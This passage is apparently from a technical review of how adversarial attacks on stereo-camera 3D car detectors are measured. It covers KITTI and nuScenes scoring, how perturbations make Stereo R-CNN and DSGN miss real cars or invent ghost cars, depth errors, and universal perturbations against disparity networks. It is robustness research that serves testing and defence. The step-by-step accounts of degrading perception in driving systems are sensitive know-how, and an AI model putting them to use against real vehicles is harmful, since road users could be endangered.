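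KITTI computes average precision (AP) by finding the highest precision at or beyond each of a fixed set of recall positions and averaging these values. Until October 2019 there were eleven positions, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Simonelli, 2019) showed that a single confident, correct detection per difficulty level then earned an AP of about 9, up to three times what some recent single-camera detectors had scored. A correct box at the top of the list gives a precision of 1 at recall 0, which is one of the eleven positions, and 1/11 is 9.1%. KITTI now uses 40 positions, starting at 1/40. An attack that made a detector miss every car but one could leave a score of 9 under the old rule but almost nothing under the new one, so attacked scores computed today aren't comparable with clean scores from older papers.

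AP depends only on the order of the scores. If an attack halved every score in the dataset, AP would not change, but software that accepts only boxes scoring above 0.5 would reject them all. The order also determines how much a ghost lowers AP. Suppose a detector finds all ten cars and also reports one ghost. If the ghost has the highest score, AP is 10/11, or 91, about the same as if the detector had missed one car and reported no ghosts (90). If the ghost has the lowest score, AP stays at 100, and it would stay there with a hundred such ghosts. In practice, those ghosts matter only if their scores are above the acceptance threshold, which AP doesn't use.

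### Heading in the KITTI scores

Average orientation similarity (AOS) adds heading to AP2D. Each box that matches a real car in the image earns a weight

(1 + cos Δθ)/2,

where Δθ is the difference between the estimated and the true orientation. Boxes without a match earn zero. At each recall position the program averages the weights over all boxes so far, including the unmatched ones, and then continues as for AP.

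A match with the correct heading earns the maximum weight of 1, so AOS equals AP2D when all headings are right and can never be higher. A heading error of 10 degrees gives a weight of 0.992, a quarter turn gives 0.5, and a half turn gives 0. The ratio of AOS to AP2D is roughly the average weight of the matched cars. It is useful because AOS alone also falls when cars are missed. But a ratio of 0.95 could mean that one car in twenty has its heading reversed or that every car's heading is off by 26 degrees, and these errors have very different effects on the software that predicts where the cars will go.

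AOS matches rectangles in the image, so it measures almost nothing about depth. A car reported several metres too far away can still receive full weight if its rectangle stays in place. *kitti native evaluation* (2017), a public version of KITTI's evaluation code, adds a score called AHS that combines heading with overlap on the ground plane. AHS falls when an attack moves a car's reported position too far, and comparing it with APBEV shows how much of the loss is due to heading.

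### Matching by distance

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2020) counts a box as a match if its centre lies within a distance d of the true centre on the ground plane, regardless of overlap. It computes AP for d = 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m and averages the results. The paper avoids overlap because small objects such as pedestrians and bicycles often have an IoU of zero after a minor position error, so camera detectors can't be ranked by it. The rule is lenient for cars, because a box shifted 2 m sideways from a car 1.6 m wide doesn't touch it, but the car still counts as found at d = 2 m.

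For the matches at d = 2 m, nuScenes also reports five average errors. The translation error is the distance between the centres in metres. The orientation error is the smallest angle between the two headings in radians, measured on the full circle, so a reversed car contributes 3.14. The others cover size, velocity and attributes such as whether a vehicle is parked. Each is an average over the recall levels above 10% that the detector reaches. If the detector doesn't reach 10% recall for a class, the evaluation sets all the errors for that class to 1.

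An attack can easily push recall below 10%, which triggers the rule that sets a detector's errors to 1. If an attacked detector has a translation error of 1.00 m, the cars it detects may be a metre out of place, or it may have found fewer than one car in ten. Published figures usually average over ten classes, which makes the cause harder to identify. If six classes have a real error of 0.7 m and four have fallen below 10% recall, the average is 0.82 m. The rule can also make a failed detector look better than it is, because random headings would give an average orientation error of 1.57 radians, which is higher than the substitute value of 1. Testers should therefore report the recall for cars next to the errors, and leave out any error set by the rule.

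A second problem is that a box more than 2 m from its car doesn't count as a match, so the translation error leaves it out. If ten boxes are each 0.5 m from their cars and an attack moves five of them another 5 m away, the translation error is still 0.5 m, because it now covers only the other five.

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines all this in one number:

NDS = (1/10) · [5 · mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))],

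where mAP is AP averaged over the distances and classes, and the sum runs over the five errors. MonoDIS, the best camera-only entry in the 2019 nuScenes challenge, had an NDS of 0.384, of which its translation error of 0.74 m earned just 0.026. However far an attack worsens the translation error, it can remove only those 0.026 through this term. The rest of the loss has to come through mAP and the other errors. MonoDIS earned nothing for velocity even without an attack, as its velocity error of 1.55 m/s was above the cap.

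For the 4.0 m car, the rules give the results below. The AOS weight applies if the rectangle in the image still matches.

| Error in the box | Ground-plane IoU | KITTI at 0.7 | AOS weight | nuScenes at 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m along the length | 0.78 | found | 1 | found, 0.5 m off |
| 1 m along the length | 0.60 | missed and invented | 1 | found, 1 m off |
| 3 m along the length | 0.14 | missed and invented | 1 | missed and invented |
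| 0.3 m sideways | 0.68 | missed and invented | 1 | found, 0.3 m off |
| 10° turn | 0.80 | found | 0.99 | found, 0.17 rad off |
| 20° turn | 0.66 | missed and invented | 0.97 | found, 0.35 rad off |
| 180° turn | 1.00 | found | 0 | found, 3.14 rad off |

The choice of scoring rule also affects which detector ranks highest. Ma (2023), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Comparisons for Image Based 3D Object Detection*, applied nuScenes-style scores to KITTI and KITTI's scores to nuScenes, and identified the score as the main reason different kinds of detector lead on the two datasets. Robustness rankings may well depend on the scoring rule too.

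### Scores meant to reflect driving

None of these scores says how much an error matters to a moving car. Several others try to come closer.

Camera-based detectors estimate depth poorly, so AP3D rejects many otherwise reasonable boxes. *LET-3D-AP* (2022) therefore shifts each predicted box before computing the overlap, to undo its error along the line of sight up to a set tolerance. If the tolerance is a tenth of the distance, a detector can place a car that is 30 m away anywhere between 27 and 33 m and still get a match. This is sensible for comparing camera detectors on ordinary images, but in a robustness test it hides the errors that an attack on stereo matching most directly causes, and an attack that stays within the tolerance does not lower the score. The score is still useful alongside AP3D, because if an attack lowers AP3D sharply and *LET-3D-AP* hardly at all, most of the lost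 cars are still in the output, at the wrong depth.

How long an error lasts also matters. For tracking, where software follows each object from frame to frame, Caesar and colleagues measure the time until an object is first detected and the longest gap in its track. They argue that many short interruptions may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds. These measures suit tests of printed patches, which stay in view. The gap measure needs labelled video, which nuScenes provides but KITTI's detection set does not. It also gives little information about the position of the tracked boxes.

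A planner-based score feeds the detected boxes and the true boxes to the same planning software and measures how far the two planned paths differ. It gives more weight to a missed car in the vehicle's own lane than to one parked behind a hedge. But the result depends on the planner, so if the planner doesn't use heading, reversing every heading won't change the path. The score also covers only the situations in the recordings, so an invented car on an empty side road has no effect unless the vehicle is turning into that road. A worse score also doesn't show which of the four errors caused it, so testers still need to count each kind separately.

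### Counting the errors one by one

In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) attacked four laser-based detectors. They reported the change in missed and invented objects, the success of the attacks at different distances, and the errors in position, size and heading of the objects that the detectors still found. Their approach can be applied to cameras with some changes.

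The tester sets the score threshold on clean images and keeps it for the attacked ones. Chandorkar and colleagues treat an object as lost if its score falls below 0.15, because planners usually accept boxes with scores down to about 0.10 or 0.15. They report that the success rates of the four attacks they checked were the same at both values, to three decimals. This suggests that the detectors produced hardly any boxes with scores between 0.10 and 0.15, so it is weak evidence for 0.15 in particular. At 0.25, the success rate of one attack rose from 0.481 to 0.543. Scores from a stereo detector will be distributed differently, so its threshold should come from its own clean results, for example the lowest value that gives at most one ghost per ten images. Results at slightly higher and lower thresholds show how much depends on the choice.

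The clean and attacked runs must use the same images. Xie and colleagues took their main clean scores from the full nuScenes validation set and their attacked scores from a small subset, so part of the difference may come from the images.

Next, the tester matches predicted boxes to labelled cars. KITTI's rule and the 2 m rule both discard the large position errors that the tester wants to measure. A window that is longer along the line of sight, where camera-based position estimates err most, works better. It could extend 2 m to either side of the line of sight and a quarter of the car's distance in each direction along it. For a car at 20 m, it would accept boxes between 15 and 25 m. The closest pairs should be matched first and each box used only once, or else a car in a queue can be matched to its neighbour's box. Boxes with the wrong class label should also be matched, so that the tester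 can list mislabelled cars separately from missed ones. Boxes in "don't care" areas should not be counted, since those areas may contain real cars without labels.

The tester then sorts missed cars by their true distance and ghosts by the distance at which the detector reports them. Chandorkar and colleagues use limits of 20, 35 and 50 m. DSGN's range ends at about 40 m, so steps of 10 m make more sense for a stereo detector. Chandorkar and colleagues expected nearby objects to be harder to attack because the laser returns more points from them, but two of their attacks worked about equally well at all distances.

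Cars that the detector missed on the clean images can't count as successes for the attack. Suppose the detector finds 800 of 1,000 cars on clean images and 500 under attack, and 480 of those 500 were among the original 800. The attack's success rate is then 320 out of 800, or 40%, although the detector now misses half of all cars. For the laser-based detectors, the corrected success rate differed from the usual one by at most 0.02. Camera detectors miss more cars on clean images, so the correction may well be larger for them. Likewise, an invented car counts as a success for the attack only if it was absent from the clean run.

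Position errors should cover only cars that the detector found in both runs. Otherwise the attacked average might improve simply because distant cars, which have the largest errors, have dropped out. If the true centre is at (x, z), the predicted centre is off by (Δx, Δz), and r = √(x² + z²) is the distance from the camera, the two parts of the error are

along = (x·Δx + z·Δz)/r and across = (z·Δx − x·Δz)/r.

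Position error has two parts, one along the line of sight to the car and one across it. A positive value means too far away for the first part and too far to the right for the second. Suppose a car is 2.8 m to the right and 20 m ahead, and the detector places it 3.08 m to the right and 22 m ahead. The error along the line of sight is 2.02 m, and the error across it is zero. The 28 cm shift to the right comes entirely from the wrong depth, which the raw coordinates don't show. The tester reports the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles of both parts for each distance group, and keeps the signs because a car that seems too near and one that seems too far away call for different reactions.

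The tester wraps each heading error into the range from −180 to 180 degrees, counts errors beyond 90 degrees in either direction as flips, and reports the median and percentiles of the rest. Chandorkar and colleagues found that heading was much more sensitive to their attacks than position or size, even for objects that the detectors still recognised. However, they report a single heading error for each combination of detector and attack, and a few reversed objects can raise that figure as much as a small turn of every object. Counting flips separately would distinguish the two cases.

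## Missed and invented cars

For each image pair, a stereo detector narrows thousands of candidate boxes to a handful in several stages, and a perturbation can interfere at each one. The detector misses a real car if the car's candidates fail at any stage. To make the detector report a car that isn't there, an attacker needs a candidate to pass every stage, but can try all the candidates in the empty parts of the scene.

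### From thousands of candidates to a few boxes

Stereo R-CNN's first network gives each anchor, or template rectangle, a score for how likely it is to contain an object. In training, Li and colleagues treat an anchor as background if its overlap with every car is less than 0.3. The left and right rectangles that come from one anchor share its score.

Several anchors usually cover the same car, so the detector removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression. It keeps the highest-scoring rectangle, deletes all others that overlap it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the highest-scoring rectangle remaining. It does this separately in the left and right images and keeps a pair only if neither of its rectangles was deleted. A second network then classifies each of the 300 highest-scoring pairs as a car or not, and the driving software accepts a car only if its score is above the threshold.

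DSGN doesn't pair rectangles, and it looks for duplicate detections in 3D space instead of in the image. When one car is behind another, they overlap in the image but not on the ground, so Stereo R-CNN may delete one as a duplicate, while DSGN normally won't.

### How a car disappears

The most direct attack lowers the car's score. If the only classes are car and background, the network computes a raw score r and converts it to

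s = 1/(1 + e^(−r)).

At an acceptance threshold of 0.5, the software drops a car once its raw score r falls below 0. A score of 0.99 corresponds to r = 4.6, and a score of 0.6 to r = 0.4. Removing the more confident detection therefore takes a change in r more than ten times as large. Detectors tend to give lower scores to distant or half-hidden cars, so these should disappear first.

Suppression can remove a car without any change to its score. Suppose two parked cars have scores of 0.95 and 0.90, and their rectangles overlap by 0.55 in the left image and 0.60 in the right. Both overlaps are below the limit of 0.7, so the detector keeps both cars. If an attack widens the higher-scoring car's rectangle in the right image until the overlap there reaches 0.72, the detector deletes the other car, even though nothing has changed in the left image.

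Pairing is another weak point. Both rectangles of a pair come from the same anchor, so the detector can't join the left view of one car to the right view of another that it found separately. But one rectangle can shift relative to the other. The second network is trained to classify a pair as a car only if the left and right rectangles each overlap their true counterparts by more than 0.5. If the best overlap in either image is between 0.1 and 0.5, the pair is used as a background example. For a car seen from behind at 20 m, about 58 pixels wide, the overlap drops to 0.5 when one rectangle shifts sideways by 19 pixels. The pair then resembles the background examples, so its score is likely to fall. A smaller shift leaves the car in the output but can change its depth.

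Even on ordinary images, the first network produces many pairs that are accurate in only one view. Li and colleagues measured the average recall of the 300 proposals, which is roughly the share of cars with an accurate enough proposal. It was 86.20% in the left image alone and 75.51% when both rectangles had to be accurate. The second network almost closes this gap, with an AP2D for moderate cars of 88.48 in the left image and 88.27 for complete pairs. An attack could therefore do damage just by stopping the second network from correcting the pairs.

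Because of the limit of 300 pairs, a perturbation can also push a car off the list without changing the car's own score, by raising the scores of enough background pairs. Those pairs would have to be spread across the image, because suppression removes pairs that lie on top of each other. An attacker probably wouldn't choose this method, but a perturbation of the whole image could have this effect as a by-product.

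If an attack raises the score of a candidate box slightly behind a car above that of the correct box, DSGN's non-maximum suppression deletes the correct one. Both boxes were candidates before the attack, which changed only their ranking. KITTI's scoring may then count a missed car and an invented one.

### How a car appears where there is none

A candidate in an empty part of the scene starts with a very low score. If it is 0.001, the raw score is −6.9, so the attack has to raise it by 6.9 to reach a threshold of 0.5. Removing a car with a score of 0.99 takes a smaller change. But an attacker trying to invent a car has thousands of candidates to choose from, and only one has to succeed.

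An attack that maximises the whole training loss causes a mixture of missed and invented cars, because the loss rises both when a real car's score falls and when a background candidate's score rises. The mixture depends on the scene and on the relative weights of the loss terms.

Two features of Stereo R-CNN may make ghosts easier to produce. One is that the background examples for the second network are pairs of rectangles whose best overlap with a car is at least 0.1 in one of the images. The network therefore learns to reject badly placed rectangles around cars, but it is trained on few or no plain walls and hedges and depends on the first network to filter those out. The other is that the depth search always picks the depth at which the colours match best, and Li and colleagues describe no test that rejects a box when even the best match is poor.

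When Zhang and colleagues ran PGD on Stereo R-CNN and DSGN, the real cars' boxes shifted slightly and many new boxes appeared where there was no car, almost all of them beside the road. Their patch produced a few invented cars inside the patch. They describe the invented cars and show examples but give no counts.

### FGSM and PGD against Stereo R-CNN

Sun and colleagues mainly studied a training method meant to make Stereo R-CNN more robust, but they first attacked the detector without any defence. They measured how much FGSM and two-step PGD, at ε = 0.7 and ε = 2, lowered each of its KITTI scores.

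The colour scale is probably 0 to 255, because Sun and colleagues also use budgets of 2.55, 5.1 and 10.2 in the 2022 journal version, and these are 1%, 2% and 4% of 255. On that scale, ε = 2 changes each colour value by less than 1% of its range.

The table gives AP2D and AOS, the version of AP2D that also rewards a correct heading.

| Score | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.7 | FGSM, ε = 2 | PGD, ε = 0.7 | PGD, ε = 2 |
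|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2D, easy cars | 99.28 | 88.29 | 76.82 | 69.55 | 53.01 |
| AP2D, moderate cars | 91.09 | 76.45 | 60.49 | 58.94 | 43.11 |
| AP2D, hard cars | 78.62 | 62.39 | 49.67 | 48.04 | 34.21 |
| AOS, easy cars | 98.42 | 87.54 | 74.73 | 66.72 | 51.48 |
| AOS, moderate cars | 89.43 | 74.11 | 57.84 | 56.04 | 40.23 |
| AOS, hard cars | 76.94 | 60.36 | 47.35 | 45.59 | 31.80 |

Two-step PGD with ε = 0.7 did more damage than FGSM with ε = 2 on both scores and at every difficulty. Computing the gradient a second time therefore increased the damage more than roughly tripling the budget did. The journal version uses 40 PGD steps against the stereo matching network AANet, but still only two against the detector.

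Hard cars lost the largest share of their AP2D. Under PGD at ε = 2, easy cars kept 53% of their clean AP2D, moderate cars 47% and hard cars 44%, and the order was the same in the other three attacks. This fits the expectation that weak detections disappear first. The hard set also includes the easier cars, so these figures probably understate the difference between a clearly visible car and a mostly hidden one.

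### The 3D scores and a probable error in the table

The 3D scores need a warning. The next table gives them under the labels that Sun and colleagues printed.

| Printed label | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.7 | FGSM, ε = 2 | PGD, ε = 0.7 | PGD, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP3D, easy cars | 54.10 | 40.52 | 26.21 | 22.52 | 9.60 |
| AP3D, moderate cars | 34.44 | 32.94 | 21.35 | 18.88 | 7.61 |
| AP3D, hard cars | 28.15 | 27.56 | 16.81 | 15.32 | 6.23 |
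| APBEV, easy cars | 68.24 | 15.52 | 13.64 | 7.02 | 3.82 |
| APBEV, moderate cars | 46.84 | 12.19 | 7.70 | 5.53 | 2.22 |
| APBEV, hard cars | 39.34 | 10.05 | 6.14 | 4.29 | 1.95 |

APBEV is higher than AP3D without an attack but lower under every attack. This reversal can't be right if both scores use the same overlap threshold. A mismatch in height can only lower the overlap, so every box that reaches 0.7 in 3D also reaches 0.7 on the ground plane.

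The simplest explanation is that the two scores were swapped in the results under attack. The paper's results for the retrained detectors show the same reversal throughout, so this isn't a typing error in a single cell. The conference slides of Sun and colleagues repeat the figures under the same labels. The journal version doesn't settle the matter either. Its text never mentions the reversal, and its figures may differ from the earlier ones because it pools two KITTI datasets to train and test the detector.

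A second explanation is that the scores labelled AP3D under attack use a looser overlap limit. When Li and colleagues switched off Stereo R-CNN's depth search, it scored 41.88 on easy cars in AP3D at a limit of 0.5 and 16.87 in APBEV at 0.7. These scores are close to the 40.52 and 15.52 reported for FGSM at ε = 0.7. Sun and colleagues state that they used a limit of 0.7 for all their scores, which counts against this explanation, but the similarity is a reason not to treat the swap as certain.

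Under both explanations, the true AP3D at 0.7 is no higher than the smaller of the two printed numbers. For easy cars under PGD at ε = 2, it would then fall from 54.10 to 3.82 or less. Even if the printed AP3D is right, it is only 9.60. Rerunning the attack would give an exact value, and this is feasible because the Stereo R-CNN code is public.

### Separating the errors

Sun and colleagues write that PGD at ε = 2 lowers the detector's performance by nearly half. This is about right for AP2D, but the 3D scores fell much more. Missed and invented cars lower both AP2D and AP3D. If they were the only errors, AP3D for easy cars would have fallen roughly in proportion to AP2D, from 54.10 to about 29. The rest of the fall must come mainly from cars that the detector still finds in the image but gives a wrong 3D box.

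The two scores tolerate very different errors. For the car seen from behind at 20 m, the rectangle can be off by 10 pixels sideways and still count as a match in AP2D, but a disparity error of two thirds of a pixel is enough to lose the match in 3D. An attack can therefore make a car count as missed in 3D while its rectangle in the image is almost correct. The table doesn't show how far the boxes moved, and many may have missed the limit by only a few centimetres. Repeating the evaluation at an IoU of 0.5 would help to check this, because boxes that had moved only slightly would count as matches again.

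Heading errors explain little of the loss. Under PGD at ε = 2, AP2D for easy cars fell by 46.3 points and AOS by 46.9. For moderate cars, they fell by 48.0 and 49.2. If the attack had greatly changed the predicted headings of many cars that were still detected, AOS would have dropped much further than AP2D. The comparison covers only cars the detector still found in the image, so it can't show what happened to the headings of the others.

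### Missed or invented?

The same table can't show how much of the AP2D loss came from missed cars and how much from invented ones. For example, in a set of scenes with 100 cars, a detector that finds 53 and invents none has an AP of about 53. A detector that finds all 100 but also reports 89 cars that don't exist, each with a higher score than any real car, also has an AP of about 53, because its precision at full recall is 100/189. The first detector could lead a vehicle to hit a car it missed, while the second would probably make it brake repeatedly for no reason.

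A precision–recall curve would distinguish a detector that misses cars from one that invents them. For the first, precision stays at 1 and the curve ends at a recall of 0.53, while for the second, the curve continues to a recall of 1 but at a precision of only 0.53. Sun and colleagues publish AP values without the curves, and their example images are the only direct evidence of individual errors. In an image attacked with FGSM, the detector misclassified one car and got a heading wrong. In an image attacked with PGD, it missed a car completely. In the only case of an invented car they describe, a model that they had already retrained to resist attacks reported a flight of granite steps as a car.

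Zhang and colleagues' results show why a description of the images isn't enough either. One PGD step of 0.4 cut DSGN's AP3D for moderate cars from 52.98 to 14.45, and three steps cut it to nearly zero for all cars. Zhang and colleagues name the ghosts as the most significant consequence of the attack. If all the correct boxes had stayed correct and ghosts alone had caused the loss, the single step would have needed at least about three ghosts for every correct box, all with higher scores than the real cars. That is possible, but an AP3D of 2, for example, would need about 25. The drift of the real boxes more likely caused much of the loss. Zhang and colleagues call this drift slight, but a sideways shift of 28 cm is enough to make a car count as missed.

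An adversarial patch at a random position made Stereo R-CNN report cars that were not there, yet its 3D average precision (AP3D) for cars of moderate difficulty fell only from 38.20 to 37.07. A tester who looked only at AP3D would conclude that the patch was almost harmless, even if one of those invented cars stood in the middle of the lane.

### Newer stereo detectors

These experiments cover Stereo R-CNN (2019) and DSGN (2020). It is an open question how the stereo detectors of 2025 and 2026 would do under the same attacks, and the older results are a poor guide because the newer designs select their boxes differently. StereoDETR finds cars in the left image only, so it has no pairs of rectangles that an attack could pull apart. Detectors of its type also usually do without suppression, because they learn to output one box per car. But StereoDETR reads a car's depth from a single point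 on a coarse map, so an attacker may be able to shift the car's detected position by changing the map at that point alone.

DDStereo has a second decoder that detects only whether an obstacle is present. If an attack deletes a car from the main output, this decoder might still detect an obstacle there. This check would be useful only if one perturbation couldn't fool both decoders, which may not hold because both use features from the same two images. To test this, an attacker would add the obstacle decoder's score to the objective for missed cars and count how often the car disappears from both outputs.

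## Errors in position

A stereo detector's position errors lie mostly along the line of sight, because a small error in matching the two images produces a large error in depth.

### From pixels to metres

Depth follows from Z = fB/d. The slope of this curve, −fB/d², gives the change in depth for a small change in disparity. Substituting d = fB/Z turns the slope into −Z²/fB, so a disparity that is Δd pixels too small places the car too far away by

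ΔZ ≈ (Z²/fB) · Δd.

With KITTI's fB of 389, an error of one pixel gives 0.26 m at 10 m, 1.0 m at 20 m and 4.1 m at 40 m. The formula treats the curve as a straight line, which works less well when the error is a large part of the disparity. At 40 m the disparity is only 9.7 pixels, so one pixel is already a tenth of it. The exact error is

ΔZ = Z²Δd / (fB − ZΔd),

which gives 1.1 m at 20 m and 4.6 m at 40 m. The last column of the table applies to a car 4.0 m long seen from behind, with everything else about the box correct.

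| True distance | Disparity | One pixel too small | One pixel too large | Pixels too small at which IoU falls to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 38.9 | 0.26 m too far | 0.25 m too near | 2.6 |
| 20 m | 19.5 | 1.08 m too far | 0.98 m too near | 0.66 |
| 30 m | 13.0 | 2.51 m too far | 2.15 m too near | 0.30 |
| 40 m | 9.7 | 4.58 m too far | 3.73 m too near | 0.17 |

An error of half a pixel therefore fails KITTI's test beyond about 23 m, or beyond about 15 m if the car is crossing the road.

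The same size of disparity error changes a car's estimated depth more when it makes the car look farther away than when it makes the car look closer. For a car at 40 m, a disparity five pixels too small gives a depth of 82 m, and one five pixels too large gives 26 m. The estimated depth grows without limit as the disparity approaches zero, but it can't fall below zero.

A depth error moves the car only along the line of sight. To move the car across that line, the attack has to change its column in the left image, and at 20 m a one-pixel change moves the car only 2.8 cm. One pixel of disparity error moves it about Z/B times as far, where Z is the car's depth and B is the distance between the two cameras. That ratio is 37 at 20 m and 74 at 40 m.

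Stereo R-CNN draws a rectangle around a car in each of the two camera images. If an attack shifts both rectangles by three pixels in the same direction, the estimated position of a car at 20 m moves 8 cm sideways. If it shifts only the right-hand one, the depth implied by the rectangles changes by about 3 m, although the later search for matching colours may correct this. A tester who finds large errors across the line of sight should therefore check where the detector locates the car in the image, since a fault in stereo matching alone would not explain them.

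### D1 error

Most experiments on stereo matching use disparity networks, which output a disparity for every pixel but no boxes. Their usual score is the D1 error, the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5% of the true value. The 5% condition matters only for disparities above 60 pixels, which on KITTI means surfaces closer than about 6.5 m.

A limit of 3 pixels is very loose for car detection. At 20 m it allows a surface to appear 3.6 m too far away or 2.7 m too near. Every car beyond about 9 m could fail the IoU test of 0.7 while the D1 error stayed at zero. The D1 error can also be misleadingly high, because it weights road and foliage pixels the same as car pixels. It is therefore good evidence that an attack has disrupted the matching, but it doesn't measure how far any car's estimated position has moved.

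### How a perturbation breaks the matching

Like DSGN, a disparity network looks for the shift at which the left and right features agree best. If the perturbation makes the features of one physical point differ between the two views, the true shift gives a worse match and the network can choose a wrong one.

The change in the pixels can be tiny because the network's layers amplify it. *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets* (Berger, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) compared the features of clean and perturbed images layer by layer in a network called AANet. The correlation between them fell from 1 to 0.76 by the end of the feature layers. The features of the same point in the left and right images also became less correlated.

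Many disparity networks, such as DSGN, output a weighted average over all candidate disparities, so a false match can shift the estimate even if it doesn't receive the most weight. Suppose a car at 20 m has a true disparity of 19.5 pixels, and a perturbation moves a tenth of the weight to a false match at 60 pixels. The average rises to 23.5 pixels, and the car appears at 16.5 m.

This averaging may also explain why attacked scenes tend to appear too near. Disparity networks search up to a fixed maximum, often 192 pixels, and most surfaces in a street scene have disparities far below the middle of that range. If a perturbation spreads the weight more evenly across the candidates, the average disparity rises and surfaces appear nearer. An even spread would give about 96 pixels, or a depth of 4 m. DSGN averages over depths from 2 to 40.4 m, so an even spread would give about 21 m, and cars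 closer than that would seem farther away. The bias of disparity networks may therefore not carry over to a detector with a different set of candidates.

Areas with little texture, such as a blank wall or a clear sky, have no unique match, so the network fills them in from what it learned in training. Wong and colleagues suggest that this is why the smallest perturbations cause errors there first. They also found that it takes much less perturbation to cause errors in white areas than in black ones, but they could not fully explain why.

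### Attacks on one image pair and on every image

Wong and colleagues ran FGSM and its multi-step form against three networks, AANet, DeepPruner and PSMNet, on KITTI's 2015 stereo pairs. Berger and colleagues later asked whether a single pair of patterns could work on every image. They started with empty patterns and added a small step for each stereo pair in a set of KITTI recordings, keeping the total within the budget.

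They optimised a tile of 64 by 64 pixels and repeated it across the whole image, instead of optimising one image-sized pattern. Each update used the gradient averaged over all copies of the tile, so the tile's effect could not depend on the road being at the bottom and the sky at the top. The table gives the D1 error on KITTI 2015, in percent, at ε = 0.02 (about 5 levels out of 255).

| Network | No attack | One pair, one step | One pair, 40 steps | Universal tile |
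|---|---|---|---|---|
| AANet | 1.33 | 42.09 | about 87 | 48.43 |
| DeepPruner | 1.15 | 59.86 | 100 | 52.74 |
| PSMNet | 3.27 | 97.33 | 100 | 87.72 |

The first three columns come from Wong and colleagues and the last from Berger and colleagues, whose clean errors were slightly higher, at 1.47%, 1.28% and 4.25%. Berger and colleagues summarise their result as a rise from 1% to as much as 87%, but those two figures come from different networks. PSMNet rose from 4.25% to 87%, and the networks that started near 1% rose to about 50%.

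Attacks computed for a single image pair still had an effect at smaller budgets. At ε = 0.002, about half a grey level, one FGSM step raised PSMNet's error to 38.11% but AANet's only to 4.18%. The universal tile had almost no effect at that budget, but at 0.005 it raised the three networks' errors to between 7.6% and 29%.

Both groups shrank the images to about half their width for at least part of this work. If they also applied the 3-pixel limit to the shrunken images, that limit equals almost 6 pixels at full size, and the errors in the table would be higher by KITTI's normal standard.

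Against PSMNet, attacking one image was almost as effective as attacking both. FGSM at ε = 0.02 on the left image alone raised the error to 96.98%. The same attack was much less effective on the other two networks, but many-step attacks on a single image also raised DeepPruner's error above 90%.

Transfer between networks depends on the kind of attack. Wong and colleagues' multi-step perturbations for AANet raised PSMNet's error to 48.08%, while those for PSMNet raised AANet's only to 8.46%. The universal tile transferred better. The one trained on AANet raised DeepPruner's error to 52.66%, almost the same as DeepPruner's own tile did. It also worked on FlyingThings3D, a synthetic dataset of flying objects, where it raised the mean disparity error of a PSMNet trained on synthetic images from 1.27 to 6.86 pixels.

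Computing the attack for one image took about 30 seconds on a 2017 graphics card, far too slow for live video. Wong and colleagues found that a perturbation computed for one frame could also disturb the next, mainly in the sky and foliage, but they had no true disparities for those frames and judged this by eye.

### What happened to the cars

The overall D1 error overstates the damage to cars. Berger and colleagues broke the error down by type of surface and found that 72.96% of sky pixels and 58.52% of vegetation pixels were off by more than 3 pixels, compared with 16.82% of car pixels and 14.19% of truck pixels. Cars have edges, lights and number plates that match at only one shift, which probably makes them harder to mismatch. Still, about one car pixel in six was wrong, and the average doesn't show whether these pixels were scattered over all cars or covered a few cars completely.

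The tile also made the scene appear closer. It raised the most common disparity from about 2 pixels on clean images to about 50. At KITTI's full image size, 50 pixels means less than 8 m away, but 2 pixels means nearly 200 m, so this shift mostly describes the sky and the distant background.

Wong and colleagues observed that even when their attack had put every pixel's disparity outside the limit, the outlines of cars and people often remained visible in the disparity map, at the wrong depth. A detector that recognised a car in such a map and trusted its depth would misplace the car rather than miss it. Their examples don't involve a detector, so this remains a hypothesis.

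These attacks maximised the size of the position error without targeting a direction, so the shift towards the camera shows which error is easiest to cause. It is little evidence of how hard it would be to make one chosen car seem farther away.

### Network parts that resist

PSMNet was the weakest network in both studies, apparently because of its design. It stacks the left and right features and leaves later layers to learn how to compare them. AANet and DeepPruner instead compute the similarity of the features directly, which Berger and colleagues call explicit matching. AANet also uses deformable convolutions, filters that select which nearby points to read instead of reading a fixed square. Berger and colleagues conjecture that these filters can avoid points where the perturbation has made the features inconsistent.

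They tested this by retraining PSMNet with deformable convolutions and explicit matching, and optimising a new universal tile against each version. At ε = 0.02, the D1 error was 87.72% for the original, 66.10% with 6 deformable convolutions and 52.10% with 25. Adding explicit matching lowered it to 39.47%. Removing the deformable convolutions from AANet raised its error from 48.43% to 54.32%. Fine-tuning the original PSMNet on perturbed images lowered its error to 35.75%, so the design changes achieved almost as much without any training on attacks.

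Changing one component at a time produced consistent results, which is good evidence that both parts help but not that they make a network safe. An error of 39% is still very high, and universal tiles are weaker than attacks on a single image pair. AANet contains both parts, yet 40 steps of the per-image attack raised its error to about 87%.

In *Towards Adversarially Robust and Domain Generalizable Stereo Matching*, Cheng, Healey and Wu (2021) removed the learned features from the matching. Their network records only whether each pixel is brighter than each of its neighbours, a method called the census transform, and then counts how many of these results differ between the left and right patches. A perturbation of at most ε per pixel can reverse a result only if the two pixels originally differed by less than 2ε, so comparisons across strong edges don't change. Cheng and colleagues report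 much better resistance to attack, with accuracy close to that of the leading networks of the time.

Part of the resistance measured for this method may come from a weak attack. The yes-or-no comparison has no usable gradient, so the attack replaced it with a very steep but smooth curve. This curve is almost flat except where two pixels are nearly equal, so it gives a gradient attack little information. Repeating the test with a gentler curve, or with an attack that needs no gradient, would settle whether the attack was too weak.

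### Pulling the two views apart

Most early attacks maximised the final disparity error. Wang and colleagues added an objective aimed at the matching itself. They shift the right feature map by the true disparity, so that each point lies on top of its counterpart in the left map, and then compute

ℓ = 1 − (F_L · F_R′) / (|F_L| |F_R′|),

where F_L is the left feature vector at a point and F_R′ the shifted right one. The value is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. The attack maximises a weighted sum of this term and the ordinary disparity loss.

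The table shows the mean disparity error in pixels on KITTI 2015, with the ordinary loss alone and with the feature term added.

| Network | No attack | One step, ordinary | One step, with features | Many steps, ordinary | Many steps, with features |
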